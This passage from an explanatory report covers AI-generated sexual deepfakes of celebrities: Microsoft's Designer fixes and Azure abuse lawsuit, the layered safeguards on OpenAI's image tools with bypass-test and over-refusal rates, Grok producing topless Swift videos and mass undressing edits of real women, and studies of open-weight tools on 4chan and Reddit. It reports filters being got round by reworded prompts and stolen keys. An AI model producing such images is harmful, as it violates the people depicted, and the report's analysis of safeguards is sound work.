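CNBC then tested the tool again. According to Neowin's summary, the newly blocked terms no longer worked, but a request for a car accident could still produce bodies with mutated faces. The tool also drew Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* in front of wrecked buildings. Microsoft had blocked some requests, but the model could still produce the kinds of picture that Jones had complained about. CNBC's reported tests concerned violence and copyright, so they do not show whether the January fix for celebrity pictures still worked.

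### Microsoft's lawsuit over celebrity images

Six months after the Swift pictures, people were again making sexualised images of celebrities with a Microsoft service, this time Azure OpenAI Service rather than Designer. Businesses pay for this service to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says its AI incident team discovered the misuse in July 2024, when somebody was using an access key stolen from a customer. Microsoft has not linked the people involved to the Telegram group.

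Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as 19 December 2024. The court made the papers public in January 2025. An amended complaint on 27 February named four alleged developers of the tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, broke into customers' accounts and resold access, along with instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft left the celebrities' names, the prompts and the pictures out of its court filings.

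According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. It accuses them of breaking US laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and of trespass and interference with its contracts. Many of these claims depend on stolen keys and unauthorised access. They would be harder to bring against someone who had typed a reworded prompt into a free Designer account in January 2024, since that person would have had permission to use the service.

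Azure's filters refused prompts for celebrity images. Microsoft says users got around some of these refusals by rewording their prompts, and that it has since dealt with the methods they used. It also says many of the pictures in this case carried Content Credentials, a digital record of origin that Microsoft attaches to images from its AI tools, which investigators used to trace them. Similar records could have helped settle the argument about the Swift pictures, if the files had carried them and the records had survived copying from site to site.

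The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit "a positive move" but was not sure it would matter in the end. The suit had some immediate effect, as the court's temporary restraining order and preliminary injunction allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the network began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

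There is no public sign of a final judgment. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions the seizure of domains in this case but no damages, arrests or convictions. The list does report arrests or prison sentences for two other cases.

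## How later image generators compare

Designer's filters relied heavily on checking what users typed. OpenAI's next image generator relied more on inspecting the finished picture. Grok, the chatbot on X, often made sexualised pictures without users having to disguise their wording. No one can enforce checks on open-weight models.

### OpenAI's generator in GPT-4o

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. It could make photorealistic images. It could also alter photographs that users uploaded, which put private people at risk as well as famous ones.

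OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three checks on each request. First, the chat model can refuse before it calls the image generator. If it goes ahead, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture and can block the request. Finally, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules check the finished picture and can withhold it. OpenAI also applies tighter limits to users it believes are under 18.

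OpenAI also changed its rule on public figures. It had tried to stop DALL-E from drawing any public figure, but it allows GPT-4o to draw adult ones, except in erotic pictures or others that break its content rules. Public figures can opt out, and OpenAI still tries to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors.

This is probably a better rule for cases like Swift's, because a check for sexual content does not depend on recognising a name. But the change removes a layer of protection. Prompts can now name Swift, so if the checks for sexual content fail, the picture will show her.

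OpenAI tested the safeguards against erotic content on 364 examples from human testers, who were free to try to bypass them, and 927 generated automatically. With every check on, the system avoided forbidden output in 97.9% of the human examples and 99.2% of the automated ones. Without the chat model's refusals, the figures were 97.1% and 99.0%, so the later checks were nearly as effective on their own. But the full system also wrongly refused 11.6% of acceptable requests in the human set and 14.1% in the automated one.

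A failure rate of 2.1% on 364 examples is about eight failures. OpenAI measured it by replaying old conversations through the finished system. That is an easier test than facing people who adapt to each refusal, as the 4chan players did. The figures also cover all erotic content, with no separate result for sexual pictures of real people.

OpenAI released Images 2.6, the newest version of its image generator, on 4 November 2026. It is faster and can make short animations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a failure in one request per million would produce about 4,000 forbidden pictures a week.

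OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the version before Images 2.6, describes checks much like GPT-4o's. A language model checks the request, and a separate safety model checks everything that goes into the generator and the picture that comes out. The system also considers an uploaded photograph together with the editing instructions, because a holiday photograph and a request to change someone's clothes can each be harmless alone. Images 2.6 probably inherited these checks, since OpenAI built 2.5's checks on the same foundations as 2.0's.

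On prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, the larger 2.5 model let through 0.52%, the smaller one 1.04% and Images 2.0 2.07%. These rates would correspond to one, two and four failures in 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. The results suggest that the filters catch nearly all of a fixed set of difficult requests, but there are too few failures to show that the filters have improved.

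OpenAI now also adds an invisible watermark to its pictures, in addition to a record of origin in the file.

### Grok and Taylor Swift

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and is built into X. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's new image and video tool had made topless videos of Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity. The reporter typed an innocent description, chose one of the resulting pictures and turned it into a video with a preset called "spicy". Direct requests for nude pictures produced only blank squares.

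Grok therefore had some working check on still pictures, though The Verge's test could not show whether it applied to the prompt or the image. Whatever check it had on videos did not work. Designer's users had to find wording that got past the filters, but Grok's own menu supplied the sexual instruction. xAI's rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the company failed to enforce them.

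### The wave of edited photographs

Reports of Grok undressing women in photographs began in May 2025. By late December, many X users were replying to women's photographs with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok was posting the results publicly. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis in ten minutes on 2 January 2026. Users did not need to misspell a name, because the photograph identified the woman, and they generally did not disguise their requests. Grok's checks on the words and the picture were either missing or set to allow such edits.

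The most quoted estimate is that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. *From Celebrities to Anyone* repeats it and credits the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. The centre drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It worked out what share were photorealistic and sexualised, including images of people in underwear or swimwear, and scaled up the result.

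The total of 3 million implies that about 13,000 of the sampled images were sexualised, which is enough for a precise estimate. The figure for children rests on only about 100 images, so sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any mistakes in judging age. More seriously, the centre did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. The share of the estimated 3 million sexualised images that were non-consensual intimate imagery is therefore unknown.

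Another analysis, reported by Bloomberg, covered 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. The centre's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour. The two analyses used different definitions and periods, and the gap is too small to cast doubt on the general scale.

xAI's first restriction, on 9 January, stopped Grok from answering image requests on X from people who did not pay. Anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X or Grok's separate app and website. On 14 January the company said X users would no longer be able to edit real people into revealing clothes. CBS News found later that month that verified users and users of the separate app still could. By 19 March xAI had limited the image tool in the app and on the website to subscribers, which reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but does not check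 what they make. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and had all restored access by 1 February. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission announced one later that month. The British and Irish data-protection authorities opened theirs in February. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices that month and summoned Musk to an April hearing, which he did not attend. Canada's privacy commissioner got furthest, finding in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. By the summer of 2026, the British, Irish, French and EU investigations had apparently led to no penalty over the images. California's attorney general was also investigating, and xAI faced lawsuits from three Tennessee teenagers,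 the city of Baltimore and the British MP Jess Asato.

### What people on 4chan were using in 2026

The best evidence of how people use open-weight models for sexual fakes comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone*, by Cui, Wu and Zhang. They collected posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes, made up of 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. Non-celebrities were the subjects of 55.8% of all the fakes and 60.3% of the videos.

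Earlier studies had found that only 4.7% of targets were non-celebrities, and the researchers see a major shift. Some of the shift is probably real, because a single photograph is now enough to make a fake. But much of it could be due to differences between the sites studied. Earlier work had looked at sites such as MrDeepFakes, which accepted only celebrity targets, whereas this 4chan board accepts anyone.

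To find out which models people had used, the researchers ran the pictures through Hive AI, a commercial classifier that ranks the models likely to have made an image. They assigned each fully synthetic image to the top-ranked model. For each video, they tested five frames and took a majority vote. They left out 2,363 photographs that someone had edited to remove clothes, because the classifier often labels such pictures as real.

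A classifier attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, a group of open-weight models, and another 15% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. These attributions are best guesses and may be less reliable when users have modified a model. The evidence that open-weight models dominate is stronger for videos than for images, since Stable Diffusion and Flux together account for less than 60% of the synthetic images.

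The researchers found only a small number of cases of people getting round the restrictions of general-purpose services. The services' filters may have improved, or people who wanted explicit pictures may have stopped bothering with those services. People may also have got round the filters without discussing their methods on a board meant for exchanging pictures.

### The forums that share the tools

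Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied how people get the tools. They analysed the text of 282,154 comments from a long-running thread on another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. They did not look at any pictures.

The 4chan users mostly wanted to make images on their own computers. They shared models, instructions and LoRAs, which are small add-on files that can enable a model to generate a particular person's face. Guides linked from the thread led to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. The Reddit forums were better places to find commercial "nudify" apps, which alter an uploaded photograph to make the person in it appear naked. Users there mentioned 54 of these apps, often with a referral link that earned the poster free credits.

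Some evidence from 4chan suggests that hosted services still matter. Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign that people often got around the limits of general-purpose models. However, a mention may be a complaint or a question, so it does not show that anyone made a picture. The thread also predates the Adult Requests data, so habits may have changed in between.

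The same study found a brief rise in mentions of tools in July and August 2025, after Civitai, the model-hosting site, removed models of real people in May. The researchers suggest that the ban may have pushed people towards 4chan. This is possible, but their data begin in June, so they can't compare mentions before and after the ban.

Neither study followed the Telegram group or the 4chan players of January 2024, or measured which tools those people used before and after Microsoft changed Designer. The studies show that many people were using open-weight models in 2025 and 2026, but they cannot show that Microsoft's filters caused people to switch to them.

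### Whether filters on hosted services are futile

A filter on Designer or ChatGPT does little to stop a determined user, who can download a model with no filters, and it may annoy people with innocent requests. *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes a guide that takes a beginner from installing the software to making pictures of a chosen celebrity, using an image model that needs only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Taking models down does not help much either. Nearly all the sexual models shared on the board were available from one archive site, and 63% of those had disappeared from their original host at least once.

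But most people who want such a picture are not that determined. The researchers counted 16,876 requests on the Adult Requests board and could match only 22.6% of them to a fake of the same person. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 62 of 17,702 requests for a picture received one. Both methods miss some fulfilled requests, and the second counts only direct replies, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, many people who wanted a fake, and could in principle have learned to make it, evidently asked a stranger instead.

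Grok gives a rough idea of what happens when those people do not need a stranger to make the images. The centre estimated that it produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day, compared with about 590 sexual fakes a day on the Adult Requests board. The comparison is crude, because the Grok figure includes swimwear and invented people, and nobody knows how many pictures people make at home and never post. Still, only very large errors would close a gap of more than 400 to 1.

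Nudify apps weaken the case for filters more than open-weight models do. They can cost as little as six cents a picture and need no skill, so someone whom ChatGPT refuses may be able to use one without learning anything about LoRAs. They are still less convenient than a button on X, and their operators, unlike someone running an open-weight model on a home computer, depend on payment companies, app stores and advertising, and can be cut off from all of them.

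Filters on hosted services therefore seem worth having, mainly because so many people use those services. They will not stop a group like the one on Telegram from making pictures, and they may even attract some people who, as Graphika found, enjoy the challenge. But they can make sexual fakes harder to create than other pictures on a tool with hundreds of millions of users.

### Laws on making and sharing

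In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, real or synthetic. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the act does not cover people who supply the tools or teach others to use them, and some 4chan users knew this and carried on. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes. Senators introduced it within a week of the Swift pictures going viral, and the Senate passed a later version in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. It still needed House approval and does not appear to have become law. Britain has gone further against makers. Since early 2026, creating such images has been an offence there, even if the maker never shares them.
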